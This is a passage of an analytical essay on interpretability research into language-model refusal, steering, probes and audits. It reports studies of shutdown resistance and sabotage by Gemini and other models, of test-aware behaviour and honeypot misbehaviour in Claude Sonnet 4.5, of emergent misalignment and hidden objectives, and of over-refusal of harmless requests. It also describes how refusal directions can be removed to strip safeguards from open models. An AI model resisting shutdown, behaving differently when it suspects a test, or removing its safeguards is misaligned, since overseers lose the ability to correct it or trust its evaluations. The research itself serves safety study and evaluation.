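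Latent Guard depended on knowing where to read the activations, but an engineer could have found the same position without any theory by trying them all, much as Arditi and colleagues tried many layers and markers. The explanation would have more practical value if it predicted when the detector keeps working. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples to accept harmful requests, and the harmfulness scores hardly changed. This fits the idea that judgement and refusal are separate, but the separation may not be what protects the detector, because the researchers saw similar results for the refusal representation.

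To get a helpful answer to a harmless request that the model refused, a developer would have to use the detector to override the refusal. In Llama 3, the detector would still have classified 21.5% of these requests as harmful.

Adjusting the strength of a refusal direction is a cruder option. Joad and colleagues built a test on which each unmodified model refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. In Gemma 2, adding any of the 11 directions at the chosen strength raised both refusal rates above 90%. Wollschläger and colleagues got a better trade-off by optimising the direction, without needing to know what it means. At any given rate of needless refusals, models refused more harmful requests with the optimised direction than with the difference of averages.

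Changing the training data may also help. Joad and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Minji Kim and Hyounghun Kim, who trained models on reasons for refusing instead of stock phrases. This reduced needless refusals while preserving safety. Developers can train on such data without reading activations, so this approach would be a sensible baseline for methods that read them.

### Editing and measuring refusal

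A developer may want a model to refuse one category of request without becoming more cautious about everything else. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) describes a way to do this by changing only the parts of the network that contribute most to refusal. It compares this method with a baseline that edits the same kind of component without selecting a circuit first, so any difference in selectivity between the two must come from choosing the circuit.

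The circuits for five categories of harm had an average overlap of 0.571. If each circuit were a random fifth of the network, the overlap would be about 0.2 or less on the usual measures, so the categories seem to share many parts. Some of these parts might matter for any kind of answer, not just refusals. The method relies on locating the influential parts, without an account of what each one computes.

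Other researchers use the direction to measure refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) recomputed the direction for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and checked that adding and removing it had the expected effects. It then measured how closely the activations for different questions aligned with the direction. Such measurements could help evaluators tell whether question format affects a model's answers on a test of dangerous knowledge. This use also requires only the direction, provided it still tracks refusal in the new setting.

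### Placing the two kinds of work

The placement questions give different answers for the study by Arditi and colleagues and for Anthropic's circuit.

| | Refusal direction | Refusal circuit |
|---|---|---|
| **Why this problem?** | Safe models need to refuse reliably, and nobody knew how they did it | It was one of several behaviours on which to try a new method |
| **What ends the work?** | A direction that controls refusal in many models | A diagram that accounts for particular refusals |
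| **What counts as success?** | Changing refusal without much damage to other abilities | Interventions that change the answer as the diagram predicts |
| **What general claim remains?** | Safety training can leave refusal dependent on something very simple | Fine-tuning may connect concepts the model already has |

The work on the refusal direction belongs in Pasteur's quadrant, fairly close to Edison's. A practical need determined the problem, and the researchers looked for the same mechanism in 13 models, although one would have been enough for a demonstration. But they stopped once they could control refusal and left others to work out what the direction means. Zhao and colleagues continued from there, and their work is closer to the middle of the quadrant because they asked a general question about judgement and action and then used the answer to build a detector.

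Anthropic's circuit work is closer to Bohr's quadrant. Besides refusal, its case studies covered addition, medical diagnosis and planning, and the researchers could call a diagram successful without making any refusal more reliable. Safety probably influenced the decision to study refusal, so one could reasonably place this part of the project just inside Pasteur's quadrant. The editing method in *C-ΔΘ* also uses a circuit, but it belongs near Edison's quadrant because its purpose is to make a model refuse the right things.

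Research on refusal directions has led to more tools so far than research on refusal circuits. This may be because a direction is easy to compute and reuse, whereas a researcher has to trace a circuit one request at a time and then interpret its features. The difference in tools isn't evidence that the circuit explanations are less accurate.

### A use for attackers

Stokes's second question is whether a use guides the research, regardless of whether that use is good. Somebody who studies refusal to remove it would belong in the same column as somebody who studies it to strengthen it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety in many languages, describes Arditi and colleagues' finding as the basis for later methods of attack and defence. Barez and colleagues list malicious exploitation among the risks of mechanistic interpretability.

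Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their work made it slightly easier to remove the safeguards from open models. They argued that it didn't substantially change the risk, because people could already do this by fine-tuning, and that policymakers needed to know how fragile the safeguards were. Wollschläger and colleagues likewise judged that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks. These arguments are reasonable, though the researchers making them have an interest in publishing.

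The finding doesn't help attackers and defenders equally. An attacker needs only one direction that works, and can use it without knowing what it represents or how many others there are, while a defender has to protect against all of them. Partial understanding may therefore help attackers first, particularly with open models, because a developer can't recall copies already downloaded. If a company keeps its weights private, outsiders can't edit the model's activations directly, but the company can still use the research for training and detection.

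### Whether better explanations make better tools

Researchers have revised their explanation of refusal several times since 2024, which makes it possible to test how useful the explanations are. If the tools work because researchers understand refusal, a better explanation should lead to a better tool.

The training method of Yu and colleagues would be a good place to start. Researchers could train copies of the same model to refuse harmful requests while they disturb its activations in different ways, with the same budget for each:

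- suppressing a random direction;
- suppressing the single refusal direction from 2024;
- suppressing several of the independent directions found in 2025;
- making whatever small change a computer search finds most damaging, with no theory of refusal.

They would then try attacks that other people devised after the training, and count needless refusals of ordinary requests. If the single direction did no better than a random one, the theory would have contributed nothing. If several directions did better than one, the research that found them would have been worth doing. The computer search is the hardest alternative to beat. Yu and colleagues report that suppressing the refusal direction comes close to the worst change such a search could find, so the explanation might be useful just because it avoids the computation a search requires.

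Studying more refusals can't show whether this understanding applies to other behaviours. Zhao and colleagues' account suggests that a model may judge something at one position in the text and decide how to act on it at another. Flattery would be a good behaviour to test next. When a user states a false belief, a model might judge the belief false at the end of the user's message but not decide to agree until the markers that follow. Researchers could write down this prediction, including the positions, before looking at any activations. If it failed in several models, the separation would probably be specific to refusal, and they would have to study flattery from scratch.

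## Does understanding a model solve problems that simpler methods cannot?

Developers can change how often a model refuses by adding a direction that nobody fully understands to its activations. This supports looking inside models, but not necessarily explaining them. Barez and colleagues built their survey around whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and they list "When Is Mechanistic Understanding Necessary?" among the field's open problems. The DeepMind team expects simple methods to be enough for most problems, while Leo Gao expects them to stop being enough. The case for use-inspired basic research depends on there being at least some problems that only understanding can solve.

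The evidence is easier to interpret if we distinguish between access to a model's internals, a human explanation of what happens there, and a practical gain over the best simpler method. For example, steering can work even when no one has explained what happens inside the model, and a model's written reasoning can provide an explanation without access to its internals.

### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

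The DeepMind team had reason to expect probes built on sparse autoencoder features to generalize better than plain linear probes. A plain linear probe can use every number in a layer's activations, including any that match the training labels by chance. A probe limited to a few features should pick up fewer of these chance matches.

Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by trying to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters. They trained probes on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the harmful test requests used jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards) that were absent from the training data. Other requests looked alarming but were harmless, such as those asking only for synonyms of the words in a dangerous text.

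The ordinary probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar requests, and the best single feature did worse. Probes with five or more features came close on familiar data but generalized less well. Training the autoencoders further on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it. The features did help the team notice that harmful and harmless training requests differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team corrected this before comparing the probes, which may have helped the ordinary probe too.

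Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. They considered a hypothetical practitioner who tries five ordinary methods and keeps whichever does best on a validation set, and asked whether adding autoencoder probes to the options would improve results on new data. When there was plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. An extra option can lower performance because it sometimes does best in validation by luck. For example, if an autoencoder probe scores 0.93 in validation against 0.92 for the best ordinary method, but 0.90 against 0.91 on new data, the practitioner will have picked the worse method.

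Autoencoder probes didn't help on average with scarce data, imbalanced classes or wrong labels either. On eight tasks with altered test data, such as text in another language, they often did worse than plain logistic regression. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls these results "substantially more negative" than those in an earlier write-up of the project.

Neither comparison directly tests human explanation, because people can train a probe on features without knowing what they mean. Marks made this point in reply to the DeepMind team, and thought it would be fairer to let people use their understanding to choose which features the probe reads. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on three tasks, with a language model in place of the person. For a probe that detects the phrase "living room", the language model ranked a feature for living rooms first and one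 for scientific equipment last. Cutting the probe from eight features to the top one raised its score on altered data by 0.024, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second task gained 0.052, and the researchers concluded that the third needed all eight features. So readable labels can improve an autoencoder probe, but the gain is only useful in practice if the improved probe also beats a plain one.

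Marks expects explanations to matter most where nobody can collect data that separates a wanted behaviour from an unwanted one. For example, a model might learn to give the answer it believes, or the answer it thinks the user believes. If the users in the training data are always right, both rules fit the data. Another researcher asked whether this would often happen in practice, since the effort spent on interpretability could go into creating the missing data.

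### Why Gemini resisted shutdown

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* needed no information about the model's internals. It adapted a test from Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. In the test, a model works through maths problems by repeatedly asking for the next one. The third problem comes with a message that asking again will shut the machine down, and this would happen before the model had submitted its answers. The researchers counted the model as complying only if it asked immediately, rather than, for example, trying to submit early or inspecting the shutdown script.

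They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version.

| Version | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| Also told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

Whenever Gemini failed to comply in the second version, its written reasoning mentioned needing to finish the task or save its progress. This led to the clearer instruction in the third version, which also worked on two OpenAI models.

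A run of 1,000 trials without a failure makes a failure rate above about 0.3% unlikely in that exact setting, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, but it is much weaker evidence about other wordings. Palisade's clarified prompts did not remove the resistance completely, and they worked less well than DeepMind's when the DeepMind researchers tried them. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, several of which sometimes sabotaged the shutdown. To the researchers' surprise, models obeyed less often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. Ambiguity doesn't obviously explain that, because the same sentence is no less clear there.

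The DeepMind researchers found an explanation in the model's written reasoning, which anybody can read. The case is therefore stronger evidence against the need to study a model's internals than against the value of explanation, although an engineer might have tried clearer instructions without reading the reasoning first.

One reader objected that the model may still have reasoned that a shutdown would stop it from achieving its goal, but given more weight to the clearer instruction. Such reasoning could become stronger in future models. A member of the team replied that instruction following and narrow reasoning about the task fully explained the results, without any general drive to survive. Gemini would comply with clear instructions under either account, so this experiment can't distinguish between them. Studying the model's internals might help, if researchers could find a representation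 that behaves differently under the two accounts.

### What steering revealed about Claude Sonnet 4.5

According to the DeepMind team, steering in Anthropic's audit showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was misaligned "at a rate of roughly 8%". Anthropic's safety report on the model, the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, supports a narrower claim.

Anthropic put the model in 100 "honeypot" scenarios, which offer an easy chance to misbehave, such as deleting incriminating files while nobody is keeping a log. It misbehaved in none of them, and over 80% of the time it remarked that the situation looked like a test. The researchers then suppressed 14 directions, one at a time. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder and four from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one a real scenario. Suppressing any of the 14 made the model remark on tests less often. Misbehaviour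 rose to at most 8–9%, and was between 0% and 5% for most directions.

The 8% is therefore about the highest of 14 results on one test. With only 100 scenarios, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%, even before allowing for the choice of the highest result. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from zero to one or a few cases, and in a test about financial crimes it stayed at zero. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but that the model had also really improved.

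Suppressing ten random features produced no misbehaviour, which suggests that an arbitrary disturbance to the model isn't enough to cause the effect. This control matches the autoencoder directions well because the researchers gave both the same strength, but they scaled the directions from contrasting prompts differently. According to the DeepMind team, one of those differently scaled directions had the largest effect.

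Anthropic's researchers said they didn't yet understand the mechanism behind these results, and they couldn't rule out that some directions represented ethics as well as awareness of being tested. When they monitored four of the features in an earlier version of the model without intervening, the features only weakly predicted misbehaviour.

As for the practical gain, a simpler method had already given the warning, because anyone who read the answers could see the model calling the scenarios tests. Anthropic also used a method called logit diff amplification, which needs only the scores that two versions of a model give each possible next word:

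amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

If the new model gives a word a score of 2.0 and the old one gives it 1.5, setting α to 1 adds the difference to the new score, producing 2.5. The resulting text exaggerates whatever changed between the versions. Amplifying the difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 made remarks about tests more frequent, and they often came earlier.

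Neither method shows what the model would do if it didn't suspect a test. Steering gave some evidence of this, and the DeepMind team couldn't think of a method likely to do better, partly because the model can recognise text written by a language model. Anthropic itself recommended more realistic tests, and a fair baseline would be to spend the same effort on writing them. Until someone tries that, the steering result is a good case for access to a model's internals, but the steering worked with very little explanation of how the model works.

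### Searching for a hidden objective

In an audit for hidden objectives, the explanation is the practical result. In 2025, Marks and colleagues audited a model they had trained to have a hidden goal, and sparse autoencoders were useful for finding it.

But investigators could also search a dataset in which a small share of the documents were obviously suspicious. Marks later said that semantic search, which finds documents by their meaning rather than their exact words, was a good baseline. He took this almost entirely as a sign that researchers need interpretability less than he had thought, because other methods made sense of training data better than people had realised.

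A developer auditing its own model also has the training data, so it is fair to compare interpretability with searching that data. Search would help much less with a goal that emerged from trial-and-error training, because no document describes such a goal. Methods that use the model's internals have a better chance of finding it. The J-space researchers' success with a hidden objective is somewhat encouraging, but they compared their method with the logit lens, which also uses internals. A comparison with semantic search would have been more informative.

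### Persona features

Fine-tuning a model on examples that are bad in one narrow way, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues studied this at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned one version of GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, it suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

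To find the cause, the researchers ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare 2.1 million features and kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They then steered the model with each of these and kept the ten that controlled misbehaviour most strongly while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. They worked out what the ten represented only after selecting them, by looking at the texts that activated them. Strengthening one, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, made ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned versions. They propose that the model already represents bad characters and that narrow fine-tuning brings one of them out.

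The researchers' remedy did not use the persona features. After fine-tuning a model on insecure code, they removed the misbehaviour completely by fine-tuning it further on 200 harmless samples. An engineer who had never heard of persona features might well have tried this. The explanation does make it less surprising that so little data is enough, if training only has to bring back a character the model already has. But there was also an easier way to reach the same idea, because reasoning models that the researchers had rewarded for bad answers sometimes wrote about taking on a "bad boy" persona.

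Early warning is a better argument for using a model's internals. The toxic persona feature sometimes predicted misbehaviour before ordinary tests showed any. This could matter when misbehaviour is rare, because a feature might be active even in answers that look fine. If a model misbehaves in 1% of its answers, testers need about 300 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). A developer would still want to know how often the feature raises false alarms after ordinary fine-tuning, and whether spending the same money on more test answers would give as much warning.

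*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, a newer study by Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), extends the explanation to pretraining data. The researchers first compared four open-weight models before and after fine-tuning that made them misaligned. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger, while features for safety and the assistant's identity became weaker. Steering single features raised misbehaviour to as much as 62% in well-behaved models and reduced it to nearly normal levels in misaligned ones. The researchers then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for the sources of these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

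If the bad characters come from such stories, a model pretrained without those stories should be harder to corrupt. A developer could remove them with an ordinary text filter and no access to internals, so someone comparing tools would credit only the filter. But the idea of what to filter would have come from the explanation, and that counts as a benefit of understanding. To test whether removing the stories helps, researchers would have to pretrain small models with and without them and then fine-tune both on insecure code. They should also remove an equal amount of other fiction from a third model's pretraining data and fine-tune that model the same way, in case any change to the data has the same effect.

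### Activations put into words

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders. It trained Claude to translate activations into text that an auditor can read without any training in interpretability.

In a passage quoted in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Anthropic acknowledged serious limits. The component that writes descriptions of activations is itself a black box. Nobody can tell which part of an activation produced which part of the description, and the component could add inferences that the activation doesn't contain. Suppose an activation represents only an email about a replacement and a deadline. A language model can easily infer that such an email belongs in a safety test, and might write that Claude suspects a test when it doesn't.

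The method provides access to a model's internals and produces descriptions that read like explanations, but it does not show how the model computes anything. The essay's criticism that it fails at understanding is fair if understanding means tracing the computation. Whether it also fails at safety depends on how often the descriptions are wrong and how people use them. A description that is sometimes wrong can still help an auditor decide where to look, provided the auditor then checks by some other means.

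Auditors could measure how much reading the activations helps by giving a second copy of Claude only the text the first copy had read and asking it to guess what the first was thinking. If these guesses led the auditors to as many real faults as the descriptions did, reading the activations would have added nothing. The auditors could also replace the activation with one from an unrelated text and check whether the description changed to match.

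### When success should carry over

All these successes come from particular models and prompts. The benefit often claimed for understanding is that it tells people when a success will carry over to new ones. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that causal inference, the formal study of cause and effect, can make this claim precise. They start with a ladder of questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

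- *Association*: does a pattern in the activations go together with a behaviour?
- *Intervention*: does changing the pattern change the behaviour, on average, over some set of prompts?
- *Counterfactual*: in this particular run, would the behaviour have been different if the pattern had been different?

Evidence that answers one question in the list isn't enough to answer the questions below it. A probe's accuracy is evidence of association, while steering is an intervention. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, using steering to suppress certain directions increased misbehaviour on certain prompts. The DeepMind team's statement that the model "did in fact show" misalignment is closer to a counterfactual claim about what the unaltered model would have done if it had not suspected a test. To support that claim, researchers would have to specify what else must stay the same and show that steering did not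 change it.

Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supported. That figure depends on how strongly one reads words such as "encodes".

Even the right kind of evidence may leave several answers open. A quantity is *identifiable* if the evidence rules out the alternatives. Suppose, to take an invented case, that a lie detector works by the formula

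score = w × D + (1 − w) × T

where D is 1 if the model means to deceive, T is 1 if the answer sounds theatrical, and each is otherwise 0. The detector flags any score above 0.5. In the training data, every lie is theatrical and every honest answer is plain, so lies score 1 and honest answers score 0 whatever the value of w. A million more examples of the same kind would reveal nothing about w. Then the model tells a lie in a flat tone, with D = 1 and T = 0, and the score is simply w. A detector with w = 0.9 catches the lie and one with w = 0.2 misses it, although both had perfect records.

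This is the basis of Joshi and colleagues' reply to pragmatic interpretability. They argue that success on a proxy task is informative about the real goal only if the task rules out other internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. They cite the autoencoder probes as an example, because the training data didn't determine which features should carry over.

That diagnosis came after the failure and doesn't fully explain it. In DeepMind's test, the ordinary probes learned from the same data, also without such a guarantee, and carried over well. The lack of a guarantee made success uncertain, but it doesn't predict failure.

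Pragmatic researchers can also act on the argument without looking inside a model, by collecting examples in which one possible cue appears without the others. One flat lie in the test data would have distinguished the two detectors. The argument matters more when nobody can collect such examples, as with models that don't exist yet. Researchers then have to assume that some part of the mechanism will stay the same. With a causal explanation, they would know which part and could check it on each new model before relying on the method.

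Joshi and colleagues list as an open question whether such criteria can predict, before anyone edits a model, where the edit will carry over. The theory defines the benefit of understanding, but to demonstrate that benefit, researchers would need to make such predictions and confirm them.

### Equal effort, equal access and unseen models

None of these studies varied access and explanation separately while holding effort equal. An experiment could do this by giving every team the same model, training data, computing budget and number of days, and randomly assigning the teams to three ways of working:

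- *Behaviour only*: the team may use prompts, written reasoning, searches of the training data and fine-tuning.
- *Internals without explanation*: the team may also train probes and steer, keeping whatever scores best without interpreting it.
- *Internals with explanation*: the team has all the same tools, but must write down what causes the fault and use that account to choose its solution.

Any team that wanted a sparse autoencoder would have to cover its training from the team's own budget. The faults should include hidden goals that no training document reveals, and faults that nobody planted, such as a model's awareness that it is being tested. Teams from all three groups would work on each fault, so that no group gets the easier ones.

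Each team would submit a procedure that other people can run and a list of situations where the team expects it to fail. The organisers would run the procedure unchanged on models the team has never seen, including some from other developers and some released after the deadline. They would count successes, false alarms and damage to the models' other abilities.

Suppose that solutions still work on the new models in 40% of cases for the first group, 55% for the second and 57% for the third. Access to internals would then have added 15 percentage points and explanation only 2, and the DeepMind team would be right to use internals without always explaining them. If the figures were 40%, 42% and 57%, nearly all the benefit would have come from explanation. The lists of expected failures would provide a second comparison, because an explanation could give useful warnings even if it didn't improve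 the solution.

A poor result for the third group would be only weak evidence against Gao's view, since today's explanations of large models are far from complete. The organisers could allow for this by including some small models trained to be easy to interpret, like those Gao's team trains. Teams could explain these much more fully. If explanation helped more with them than with ordinary models of the same size, funders would have a reason to keep paying for the ambitious programme. If it didn't, those who want complete explanations for safety would have to say why completeness should matter only in larger models.
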